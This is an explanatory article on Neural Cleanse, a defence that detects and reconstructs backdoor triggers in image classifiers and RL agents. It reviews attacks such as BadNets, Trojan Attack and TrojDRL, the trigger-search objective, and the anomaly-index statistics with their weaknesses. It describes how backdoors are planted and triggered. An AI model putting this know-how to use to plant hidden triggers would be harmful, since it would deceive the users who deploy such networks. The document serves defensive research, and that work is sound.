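# Neural Cleanse: reconstructing and removing backdoor triggers in image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents

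## Backdoors in classifiers and agents, and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour hidden in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input the network behaves like a normally trained one, so the usual accuracy tests do not expose the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for finding and removing backdoors in image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For each class, the method computes the smallest change that would make the network assign any picture to that class. It treats an abnormally small change as evidence of an attacker's trigger.

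The method is old by the standards of the field, but people still use the approach it started, called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits Neural Cleanse as the first method of this kind. A US intelligence research programme that started in 2020 ran competitions between detectors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in those competitions. It also lists the complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem.

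### The sticker on the sign

Suppose a classifier identifies traffic signs from a car's camera, and an attacker has made it classify any sign with a certain yellow sticker as "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of signs with the sticker that the classifier labels "speed limit".

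The example is close to a real experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which built a detector for three classes of US traffic sign (stop, speed limit and warning) and then made backdoored versions of it. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

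Some of the damage doesn't show in the averages. In the version with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer could have noticed the drop by comparing the network with one trained without the backdoor, but buyers normally have only the network they were given.

In this experiment, the trigger changed only how stop signs were classified. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor more strictly, requiring that the trigger send any input, whatever its true class, to the same target class. Their method depends on this because it searches for one change that works on every image.

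### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't need to take part in training and doesn't change the network. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model. The alteration usually works on only one image, but the yellow sticker works on all signs because the attacker's tampering made the network respond to it.

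That distinction is not sharp. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, use the term "ghost" backdoor for a universal adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker computes to fool a network with no backdoor on many or all inputs. Unlike a universal patch, which depends on the network, a backdoor trigger can be any pattern the attacker chooses. A trigger also usually succeeds far more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular output. A defender who searches for a pattern that makes the network classify every image as "speed limit" may well find one even if the network has no backdoor, so finding one is not enough to show that a backdoor exists. Wang and colleagues therefore judge the patterns by their size.

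Data poisoning means tampering with the examples from which a network learns. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but most kinds of poisoning involve no trigger. NIST separates availability poisoning, which makes the network worse on everything and so lowers its measured accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which changes the answer on a few chosen inputs. In both cases the network goes wrong on inputs that nobody has altered. If someone labels pictures of Barack Obama's face as Bill Gates, Wang and colleagues count that as poisoning and not as a backdoor. A backdoor attack requires tampering with the network and then with the input at the moment of use. In the running example, somebody must interfere with the classifier and somebody must later put a sticker on a sign.

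### What the defender has, and has to do

Wang and colleagues imagine a user who obtains a network that somebody else has already infected. Either the user outsourced the training to a malicious or compromised company, or a third party altered a finished network and put it up for download. The user has:

- the trained network,
- a set of correctly labelled clean images for testing it,
- enough computing power to test and modify it, such as a rented graphics processor.

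The user has no poisoned training data and no images containing the trigger, and does not know the target class or even whether a backdoor exists. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker leaves most classes uninfected. Otherwise, a comparison between classes would have no normal group as a baseline.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) lists Neural Cleanse among the backdoor defences that require both the model's internal weights and clean data. A user who can only send queries to a model on a supplier's server therefore cannot run it as designed.

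The defender has three tasks. Detection means deciding whether the network has a backdoor and, if so, which class is the target. Identification means reconstructing the trigger. Removal, which Wang and colleagues call mitigation, means making the backdoor harmless, either by filtering out inputs that carry the trigger or by changing the network so that it no longer reacts to the trigger.

A user who detects a backdoor should sometimes discard the network. But the task may be so unusual that no one else supplies a network for it, or the user may depend on a particular base network from one owner. Users who have only the infected network and some test images, without the original training set, cannot train a replacement.

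Partial retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign network and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the old trigger was present. For a network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

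Wang and colleagues tested their method on six networks that they knew to be infected. They made four of these themselves using the BadNets attack, in which the attacker controls the training and adds altered examples. One of the four read handwritten digits, another read German traffic signs, and the other two recognised faces. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 2.62 percentage points.

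The remaining two networks came ready-made from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, whose method is usually called the Trojan Attack. The attacker alters a finished network without access to the original training data, and fits the trigger to the network so that it strongly activates certain internal neurons. Both networks recognised 2,622 faces, and their triggers covered 7% of the image. Testing both kinds of attack was sensible, since a method that worked only on small white squares chosen by its own inventors would have been of little use.

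### Agents that act over time

A classifier gives one answer per picture, whereas an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it encounters next. Reinforcement learning trains such agents by trial and error. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the agent learns to move a paddle to hit a ball at a wall of bricks.

At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in Breakout is a colour image of the screen, 210 by 160 pixels. It then chooses one of four actions, which the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* documentation lists as do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures immediate success, here the points for any brick it has just destroyed. An episode is one complete run of the game, until the player has lost all five lives.

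The policy is the function by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In all the cases that follow it is a neural network. Training does not aim at the next reward but at the return, the total reward over the rest of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k+1$ steps after time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point at $k = 100$ adds about 0.37 to the return. Discounting lets an agent value breaking a brick now more than breaking it later, while still giving weight to both.

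Many training methods use a second network as well. A value network estimates the return that the agent will collect from a given state, or from taking a given action in that state. In symbols, the two versions are

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen next if the agent keeps following its policy. During training, the difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Where the policy is a separate network, the agent can play without the value network, so a supplier can hand over the policy alone.

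The 2019 method does not carry over directly to a Breakout policy, even though the policy, like a classifier, takes an image and picks one of four options. Nobody can supply a set of correctly labelled observations, because in many situations left and right are equally good, and an agent can often recover from one bad move. The harm lies in the return over the whole episode. For example, the ball in Breakout does not appear until the player fires, so an agent that keeps choosing to do nothing after losing a life will wait forever, with no reward and no end to the game. Choosing to do nothing in the middle of a rally may do no harm.

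### Patches and sequences

The trigger of a backdoored agent can take two forms. One is a patch trigger, a small visual pattern in a single observation, similar to the sticker on the sign. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) used a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the most recent frame, in Breakout and five other Atari games. The backdoored agents played about as well as agents without a backdoor until the patch appeared, and then played badly.

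Some of these backdoors forced the agent to take one chosen action, called the target action. Others had an untargeted trigger, which made the agent act at random. Kiourti and colleagues compare this random behavior to random steering in a self-driving car. Any method that looks for a single suspicious output has difficulty with untargeted triggers, since there is no such output to find.

The other form is a sequence trigger, spread over several time steps. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) studied contests between two simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling, in which an attacker controls the opponent but cannot edit the agent's input directly. The trigger was the opponent standing still, which lowered the agent's winning rate by 17% to 37%, depending on the game. The agent's network had a memory, so the failure could continue after the opponent started moving again. A defender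 who inspected the observations one at a time would find nothing odd, because it is ordinary for an opponent to be motionless in a single frame.

Chen and colleagues treat a patch as a sequence trigger of length one. Searching for a trigger is much harder in the general case, because a sequence can run over tens or hundreds of steps.

### Where policies come from

Backdoors in agents matter in practice only because people run policies that they did not train. Training an agent takes a great deal of interaction with its environment, careful reward design and much tuning, and Chen and colleagues report that practitioners increasingly take pre-trained policies from vendors and public repositories instead.

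This has become easy in robotics. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from Hugging Face that lets a user deploy a trained policy in fewer than 40 lines of code. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 robot datasets in the library's format. Many of these policies learn by imitating human demonstrations rather than from rewards, but the user still has to trust a stranger's network. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) adds that practitioners tend to leave third-party training code and network designs almost untouched, because even small changes can spoil performance.

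Even users who train their own agent may be exposed. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, showed that a downloaded opponent can plant a backdoor in an agent that trains against it, without access to that agent's observations, rewards or weights. The attack's peak success rate exceeded 90%. They also cite 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from Hugging Face, though that total is not specific to control policies.

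NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders sent in. None involved a hidden trigger in a downloaded network. The case for worrying about backdoored policies therefore rests on laboratory demonstrations and on how freely people share these networks. It is hard to know how reassuring the lack of recorded incidents is, since a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet would not appear in such a list.

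## Reconstructing the smallest trigger for each class

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Getting an ordinary network to label a picture of a stop sign "speed limit" takes a large change, because the picture has to move from one region into another. A backdoor is a shortcut between the regions. Adding the yellow sticker to a picture of any sign is enough to get that label, so the change needed is at most the size of the sticker.

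Wang and colleagues express this as two inequalities. Let $T_t$ be a trigger for the target class $t$, and $|T_t|$ its size. Let $\delta_{i \to t}$ be the smallest change that moves all inputs of class $i$ into class $t$, and $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ the smallest change that moves all inputs there, whatever their class. The first observation is that, for every class $i$,

$$\delta_{i \to t} \le |T_t|, \qquad \text{and, since one trigger serves all classes,} \qquad \delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t|.$$

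This follows almost from the definition of a trigger. The trigger is itself a change that moves every input into class $t$, so the smallest such change cannot be larger. (Real triggers fail on a few percent of inputs, so the inequality holds only approximately.) The second observation compares the target class with the others:

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

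The new part, the "much smaller than" sign, is an assumption the method depends on. It holds only if the attacker kept the trigger small, which Wang and colleagues expect of anyone who wants to avoid notice. It also requires that no single small change can move inputs from every other class into an uninfected one. No theorem guarantees either condition.

The defender computes the smallest trigger for each class, which gives 43 candidates for a 43-class traffic sign network. The defender then uses a statistical test to check whether any candidate is abnormally small.

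### Why the search looks at inputs

The same group had first tried to find backdoors by looking inside the network. Yao (2020), in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, describes two failed attempts. In one, the researchers switched off the neurons least active on clean images, hoping that these were reserved for the trigger. Switching off 78.1% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of the traffic sign network reduced accuracy on clean signs to 60.4%, but the attack still succeeded more than 82.3% of the time.

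The other attempt used the weights of the final layer. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned images should leave each weight balanced between the two. Computing how each weight would change in further training on clean images alone should then reveal the weights that the backdoor had shifted. Most of these weights were connected to the target class in a digit network, but in the traffic sign network they were scattered over other classes. Yao found that the trigger in the traffic sign network worked by lowering the scores of the other classes, which left the target class with the highest score.

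A search over inputs avoids this difficulty because it uses only the network's output, so it works the same way whether the trigger raises one score or lowers forty-two.

### Mask and pattern

The search needs a general description of what it means to put a trigger on an image. Wang and colleagues use two arrays, a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. Stamping them onto an image $x$ gives a new image $x' = A(x, m, \Delta)$:

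$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j}) \cdot x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j} \cdot \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, and $c$ is the colour channel (red, green or blue). For every pixel, the pattern holds a colour and the mask holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the image. A pixel keeps its original colour at $m_{i,j} = 0$ and takes the pattern's colour at $m_{i,j} = 1$. For example, if a pixel's red value is 100, the pattern's red value is 255 and the mask is 0.2, the stamped red value is $0.8 \cdot 100 + 0.2 \cdot 255 = 131$.

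The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied used masks of only zeros and ones, just as a real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't. The search also allows values in between because it uses gradient descent, which improves the result through repeated small adjustments. If each mask value had to be 0 or 1, small adjustments would be impossible, and the defender would have to try combinations of pixels instead. A 32-by-32 image has $2^{1024}$ such combinations.

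The mask has no index $c$, so each pixel has one mask value for all three colour channels. The mask therefore specifies where and how strongly the trigger covers the image, and the pattern specifies its colour. Completely overwriting one pixel adds 1 to the mask size, whether the new colour is white or pure red. If the trigger is fully opaque, the mask size is the number of pixels it covers, so a 4-by-4 square has a mask size of 16.

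### The objective

For a candidate class $y_t$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\, \Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \cdot |m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

where $f$ is the network, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and $X$ is a set of clean images. The first term, $\ell$, is the cross-entropy, which measures how far the network is from choosing the candidate class. It equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives that class. At $p = 0.01$ the cross-entropy is 4.6, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.01. Averaged over many images, it is low only if the same mask and pattern work on nearly all of them.

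The second term, $|m|$, is the L1 norm of the mask, which is simply the sum of its entries because mask values are never negative. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes each unit of mask. With $\lambda = 0$, the search could change the entire image, and with a very high $\lambda$, the mask that minimizes the loss would be empty and change nothing.

A toy network shows how the two terms work together. Suppose that all inputs are black 10-by-10 images, with black as 0 and white as 1, and that the pattern is white everywhere. The stamped value of each pixel then equals its mask value. Suppose also that the candidate class wins once a weighted sum of these values exceeds 4:

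$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k \, m_k > 4$$

If no backdoor exists and every weight $w_k$ is 0.5, the mask values must add up to just over 8. Now suppose a backdoor gives one pixel a weight of 5. A mask value just over 0.8 on that pixel is enough by itself, since $5 \cdot 0.8 = 4$. The mask size falls by a factor of ten, and the position of the remaining mask value shows which pixel is the trigger.

Gradient descent finds that pixel because a given amount of mask adds the same amount to the L1 norm at every pixel. Moving 0.1 of mask from an ordinary pixel to the special one leaves the mask size unchanged and raises the weighted sum by 0.45. The search keeps moving mask this way until the ordinary pixels have none left.

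Penalizing the sum of the squares instead would spread the mask across the whole image, because small values add almost nothing to that penalty. The solution with the lowest penalty would put 0.40 on the special pixel and 0.04 on each of the other 99, tinting the whole image faintly grey. These values add up to about 4.4, more than five times the total for the L1 solution. However, the L1 norm doesn't always favor a mask with fewer pixels. When pixels have equal weight, only the sum of their mask values affects the penalty, so in the network without a backdoor, sixteen half-grey pixels have the same penalty as eight white ones.

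### Running the search

Wang and colleagues mostly used the training images as $X$, but their intended user would often not have these. They therefore repeated the detection experiments with half of the test images and separated infected from clean networks just as well. The published code discards the images' labels before the search and sets the candidate class as the desired output for every image, so the reconstruction can run without correct labels. Correct labels still matter for measuring accuracy and repairing the network.

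Wang and colleagues also required each trigger to make the network assign more than 99% of the stamped images to the candidate class. They report that detection was not sensitive to the exact threshold. No fixed $\lambda$ would meet this requirement for every class while keeping the masks small, so they adjusted $\lambda$ during the search.

Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the part of the code that runs the search, gives the schedule. A step consists of several small batches of images, with an adjustment of mask and pattern after each batch. By default:

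- $\lambda$ starts at 0, so at first the search only has to find something that works.
- After 10 steps in a row with a success rate of at least 99%, $\lambda$ takes a preset initial value.
- From then on, 10 successful steps in a row multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5.
- Ten steps in a row below 99% divide it by $1.5^{1.5}$, about 1.84.

A comment in the code gives the divisor as the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, but the calculation uses the larger number, so one cut undoes one and a half increases. When the mask becomes too small to work, the penalty on its size therefore falls faster than it rose. Over time the success rate stays near 99%, with a mask about as small as that rate allows.

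The search keeps the smallest mask that reached 99% in any step. It stops when $\lambda$ has gone both up and down at least once and 20 steps in a row have failed to shrink the best mask by more than 1%. If no mask ever reaches 99%, the code returns the last one it computed, so a user who looks only at the output files could mistake a failed search for a successful one.

Mask values must stay between 0 and 1, and colours between 0 and 255. To keep them there, the code adjusts unrestricted numbers and passes them through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that it rescales to the allowed range. It adjusts the numbers with Adam, a form of gradient descent that sets each number's step size using running averages of its recent gradients. Wang set the two averaging constants to 0.5 and 0.9 instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.999. This gives recent gradients more weight in the averages, which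 probably helps when $\lambda$ keeps changing the objective.

The search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible trigger. In the stamping formula, the effect of a pixel's colour is proportional to its mask value. When the mask value is close to zero, the search gets almost no information about which colour would work there, so it may never restore a pixel that it dropped early with the wrong colour. The computed mask size is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum for a 99% success rate. Some later methods changed the objective to get closer to that minimum.

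Because the 99% rule lowers $\lambda$ whenever a trigger stops working, the search usually finds a working trigger for every class, infected or not. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) measured this on versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text descriptions. The reconstructed triggers succeeded 99.3% to 99.5% of the time on models with four kinds of backdoor, and 99.6% of the time on a clean model. The masks were smaller on the backdoored models, with sizes from 575 to 4,896, compared with 9,875 on the clean one.

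### The cost of scanning every class

The search runs separately for each class, so the total time grows with the number of classes. For a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on one Titan X graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in all. They estimated that a full scan would take up to 17 days for the two Trojan Attack networks, which are larger and have 2,622 classes each. The searches are independent, so several processors can share them, but the time falls only in proportion to the number of processors.

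Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by stopping most of the searches early, since the first few iterations find a rough version of the trigger and the rest refine it. In this faster variant, the defender starts the searches for all classes together and ranks the classes by mask size after each iteration. In the face network, after the first ten iterations, about 80 of the 100 classes with the smallest masks stayed the same from one iteration to the next. Most searches stop once this overlap has stayed above 50 for ten iterations in a row.

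The defender then runs the full search on those 100 classes and on another 100 chosen at random, which provide the statistical test with a baseline for normal mask size in this network. The early phase took 35 minutes and the full searches 44 minutes, for a total of 1.3 hours, a 75% reduction in time. The variant still identified the infected class, whose rank had settled after about 12 iterations.

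The saving depends on the infected class's mask shrinking early, because an infected class whose mask shrank late would be dropped before its full search. To make the early mask sizes more informative, the code lets the user start $\lambda$ at its initial value instead of 0, so the search penalises large masks from the first step.

Neural Cleanse can still be slow on newer hardware. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed several reconstruction methods on an RTX 3060 graphics card in *Isolate Trigger*. Neural Cleanse took 2.3 seconds per sample on a network with ten digit classes, 75 seconds with 43 traffic sign classes and 250 seconds with 83 faces. The networks also differ in size, so the number of classes explains only part of the increase.

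### How close the reconstructed triggers come

Wang and colleagues compared the reconstructed triggers with the real ones in the six networks from the 2019 experiments. The table gives the mask sizes and a measure of how much the two triggers rely on the same neurons.

| Network | Original mask size | Reconstructed mask size | Overlap of strongest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
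| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In all six cases the reconstructed mask was smaller than the original, as the first inequality predicts. In the four BadNets networks, whose trigger was a white square in the corner, the reconstructed trigger was recognisable and appeared in the same place as the square. Some pixels were missing in the digit and PubFig networks, and many pixels in the colour images were not white. The match in size also varied among these four networks, with the PubFig trigger shrinking to 30% of its original size.

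For the two Trojan Attack networks, the reconstructed triggers appeared in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the originals. Wang and colleagues describe both as at least an order of magnitude smaller than the originals. By their own measurements, this is true for Trojan Square, whose reconstructed trigger was eleven times smaller, but not for Trojan Watermark, whose trigger was only about six times smaller.

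The reconstructed triggers all had success rates above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0% for the originals. This is weak evidence that they match the originals, because the search selected them for their success rate.

Comparing neuron activity is a better test of how closely a reconstructed trigger matches the original. For each network, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on images with a trigger than on clean ones. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1% of these neurons to zero. They then measured the average activity of that top 1% on 1,000 clean images, with and without each trigger. In the traffic sign network, it was 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the original. Across the four BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger produced between 74% and 89% of the activity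 that the original did.

In the Trojan Attack networks the figure was only about half. Wang and colleagues also picked the top 1% of neurons separately for each trigger and divided the number of neurons in both groups by the number in either, so identical groups would score 1. The Trojan Attack networks score 0.10 and 0.12 in the last column of the table, which means that most of the neurons that respond best to the reconstructed trigger are not among those that respond best to the original. This small overlap makes it doubtful that both triggers activate the same backdoor neurons in these networks, although Wang and colleagues conclude from the activity measurements that they do. The reconstructed trigger partly activates the attacker's neurons, but it seems to get much of its effect through other neurons.

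### Why a working trigger can look different

Some of the difference comes from the objective. If a network reacts to 12 white pixels as reliably as to 16, the penalty on mask size removes the other four. The network also learns to react to some features of the sticker rather than to its exact shape and colour, and a slightly different patch may have those features more strongly than the original.

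In the Trojan Attack, the attacker designs the trigger to excite a few chosen neurons and alters the network so that these neurons lead to the target class. Wang and colleagues believe that this alteration also affects other neurons, so the network reacts to a wider range of patterns than the attacker intended. The search returns the smallest pattern it can find, which is another reason the result may differ from the attacker's trigger.

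More recent work suggests that this happens with ordinary backdoors too. A network's inner layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the final layer uses these to choose a class. Many different images can have nearly the same features. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor as a region of this feature space that leads to the target class, and the attacker's trigger as only one way to reach it.

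To test this, they measured the average shift that the original trigger causes in the features, then moved the features of 100 trigger-free images in the same direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. They also produced image changes that looked unlike the original trigger but shifted the features in the same direction, and these usually led the model to predict the target class.

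However, each of these changes was specific to one image, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a single change that works on all images. Abad and colleagues leave open whether a second universal trigger generally exists. Their results explain how a reconstructed trigger could activate the backdoor without resembling the original, but they don't show that any particular reconstructed trigger does so.

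A pattern can also reach the target class without using the backdoor. For example, drawing enough of a person's face onto every image will make even a clean network classify the images as that person. When Sun and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on backdoored face networks, it tended to reconstruct the target person's facial features instead of the trigger. These reconstructions succeeded 99% of the time, both when the real trigger was a coloured square and when it was a smile.

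Sun and colleagues used simpler networks and got lower success rates than the 2019 experiments, with 81% for a square trigger on digits and 71% for one on traffic signs. A search that had met the 99% requirement should have done better, at least on the images it used. The searches may have ended without meeting it, or their settings may have differed from the original ones. The success rate was only 30% on digits and 8% on traffic signs for a pattern of faint stripes over the whole image, which breaks the assumption that the trigger is small.

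## Deciding from trigger sizes whether a model is backdoored

The search gives the defender one mask size per class. To decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues compare the mask sizes of classes within the same network, because no fixed pixel threshold would suit every image size. The infected class in the PubFig face network had a mask size of 171 in images of 50,176 pixels. A mask of that size could cover about a fifth of a 784-pixel digit image.

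### The anomaly index

Suppose a network has ten classes and the search returns masks of size 12, 61, 66, 70, 74, 78, 81, 85, 90 and 97. The median, or middle value, is 76, halfway between 74 and 78. The distances from the median are 64, 15, 10, 6, 2, 2, 5, 9, 14 and 21. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 9.5.

The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by a scaled version of the MAD:

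$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - M|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the mask size of class $i$ and $M$ is the median size. The constant turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations and the constant is $1/0.6745 = 1.4826$. In the example, the scaled MAD is 14.1. The class with mask size 12 has an index of $64/14.1 \approx 4.5$, and no other class exceeds 1.5.

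A standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. The nine larger masks have a standard deviation of 10.9, and adding the mask of 12 raises it to 22.4. The suspicious class then lies only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. A single extreme value barely changes the median and the MAD. If the smallest mask shrank from 12 to 2, neither would change.

Wang and colleagues flag a class as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. A very large mask only means that inputs are hard to push into that class. If the largest mask in the example were 150 instead of 97, its class would have the highest index, 5.3, but the test would correctly not flag it.

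### The 2019 results

Wang and colleagues tested the index on five recognition tasks. They infected four of the networks themselves, choosing the target class at random, and images stamped with the white square made up 10% to 20% of the training data. They also trained a clean version of each of these networks with the same settings. The two Trojan Attack networks came from the same original face network, so the comparison involved six infected networks and five clean ones.

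| Infected network | Classes | Attack success rate | Uninfected classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 99.9% | 0 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 97.4% | 0 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 97.2% | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 97.0% | 0 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 99.9% | 1 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 97.6% | 0 |

In every infected network, the smallest mask had an index above 3 and belonged to the true target class. Every clean network's index stayed below 2. But the sample was very small, and five clean networks without a false alarm are statistically compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 45%.

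The test also flagged 24 uninfected classes, 23 of them in YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues argue that these warnings are still useful to the user because the flagged classes are more vulnerable than the rest. They add that repairing the falsely flagged classes as well reduces accuracy by less than 1%.

Later work supports the claim about vulnerability. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found at least one "natural backdoor" in each. A natural backdoor is a fixed change to the input that makes the model choose a wrong class, although nobody planted it. In one network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.8% of the test images to a single class. The planted trigger they show for comparison covered 4.6% of the image.

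But this makes the test worse for its original purpose, which is to detect whether a supplier tampered with a network. Natural and planted shortcuts raise the same alarm, and if a natural shortcut can be smaller than a planted one, a user cannot tell them apart by mask size alone.

Success rates may also help show whether a model is backdoored. Reese and colleagues report an experiment in which evaluators optimised patches on clean and infected traffic sign networks. Small patches on the sign succeeded less than 80% of the time unless they had recovered part of a planted trigger's behaviour, while the planted triggers worked nearly every time. The 93.8% success rate that Tao and colleagues measured suggests that other networks may not show this gap.

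Ex-Ray, a filter from the same US research programme, compares a reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. It looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping their activity between images of the two classes also swaps the network's answers. For two people who differ only in their noses, these would be the neurons that respond to noses. If a trigger acts mostly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that adding this filter improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

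### How much an index above 2 means

Wang and colleagues write that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This misreads the normal curve, in which about 95% of ordinary values lie within two standard deviations of the centre. The probability that a value further out comes from a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of classes. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values fall more than two standard deviations below the centre. If the mask sizes of a clean network followed this distribution independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% with ten classes and 63% with 43. With 1,283 classes, the expected number of false alarms would be 29.

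The normal curve predicts 29 flagged classes, close to the 23 in the infected YouTube Face network, so chance variation could account for those 23 without any special vulnerability. But the same calculation also predicts 29 for the clean YouTube Face network, which had none. The normal curve must describe at least one of these two networks badly.

There is good reason to doubt that mask sizes are normally distributed in general, since they cannot be negative and their distribution is skewed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the MAD also measures the spread of skewed data, but the constant 1.4826 and the 95% figure still come from the normal distribution.

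Because a mask's size cannot be less than zero, the index of a class with a small mask also cannot exceed the median size divided by the scaled MAD, which is 5.4 in the ten-class example. If mask sizes vary so much that the scaled MAD is more than half the median, the test cannot flag any class, however small its mask.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reported less favourable results than the 2019 experiment. Qiu, Ma and colleagues used four network designs with 19 to 152 layers, whereas the 2019 traffic sign network had eight. They trained a clean and an infected version of each design, once on traffic signs and once on ten classes of everyday objects. The method should have handled the triggers easily, since they covered only 3.5% of the image and succeeded more than 99% of the time. The index flagged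 three of the eight infected networks and two of the eight clean ones.

Some newer detectors replace the fixed threshold with a calculation that takes the number of classes into account. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a method for language models, fits a distribution $G$ to the scores of all classes except the most extreme one, whose score is $\mu^*$. With $K$ classes, it then computes

$$p = 1 - G(\mu^*)^{K-1}$$

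This is the probability that at least one of $K-1$ ordinary classes would score as high as $\mu^*$ by chance. The method reports a backdoor if $p$ is below, for example, 0.05. For normally distributed mask sizes, this rule would raise the threshold from 2 to about 2.5 with ten classes, 3.0 with 43 and 3.94 with 1,283. The rule would not flag the infected class in YouTube Face, because its index of 3.91 is slightly below the threshold for 1,283 classes.

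The result still depends on choosing the right distribution. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), which describes winning entries in an AI contest, uses an exponential distribution for the highest confidence that the search reaches in each class. The contestants tried every distribution in a standard software library and kept the one that best separated clean from backdoored models. A different distribution might work better for another collection of models.

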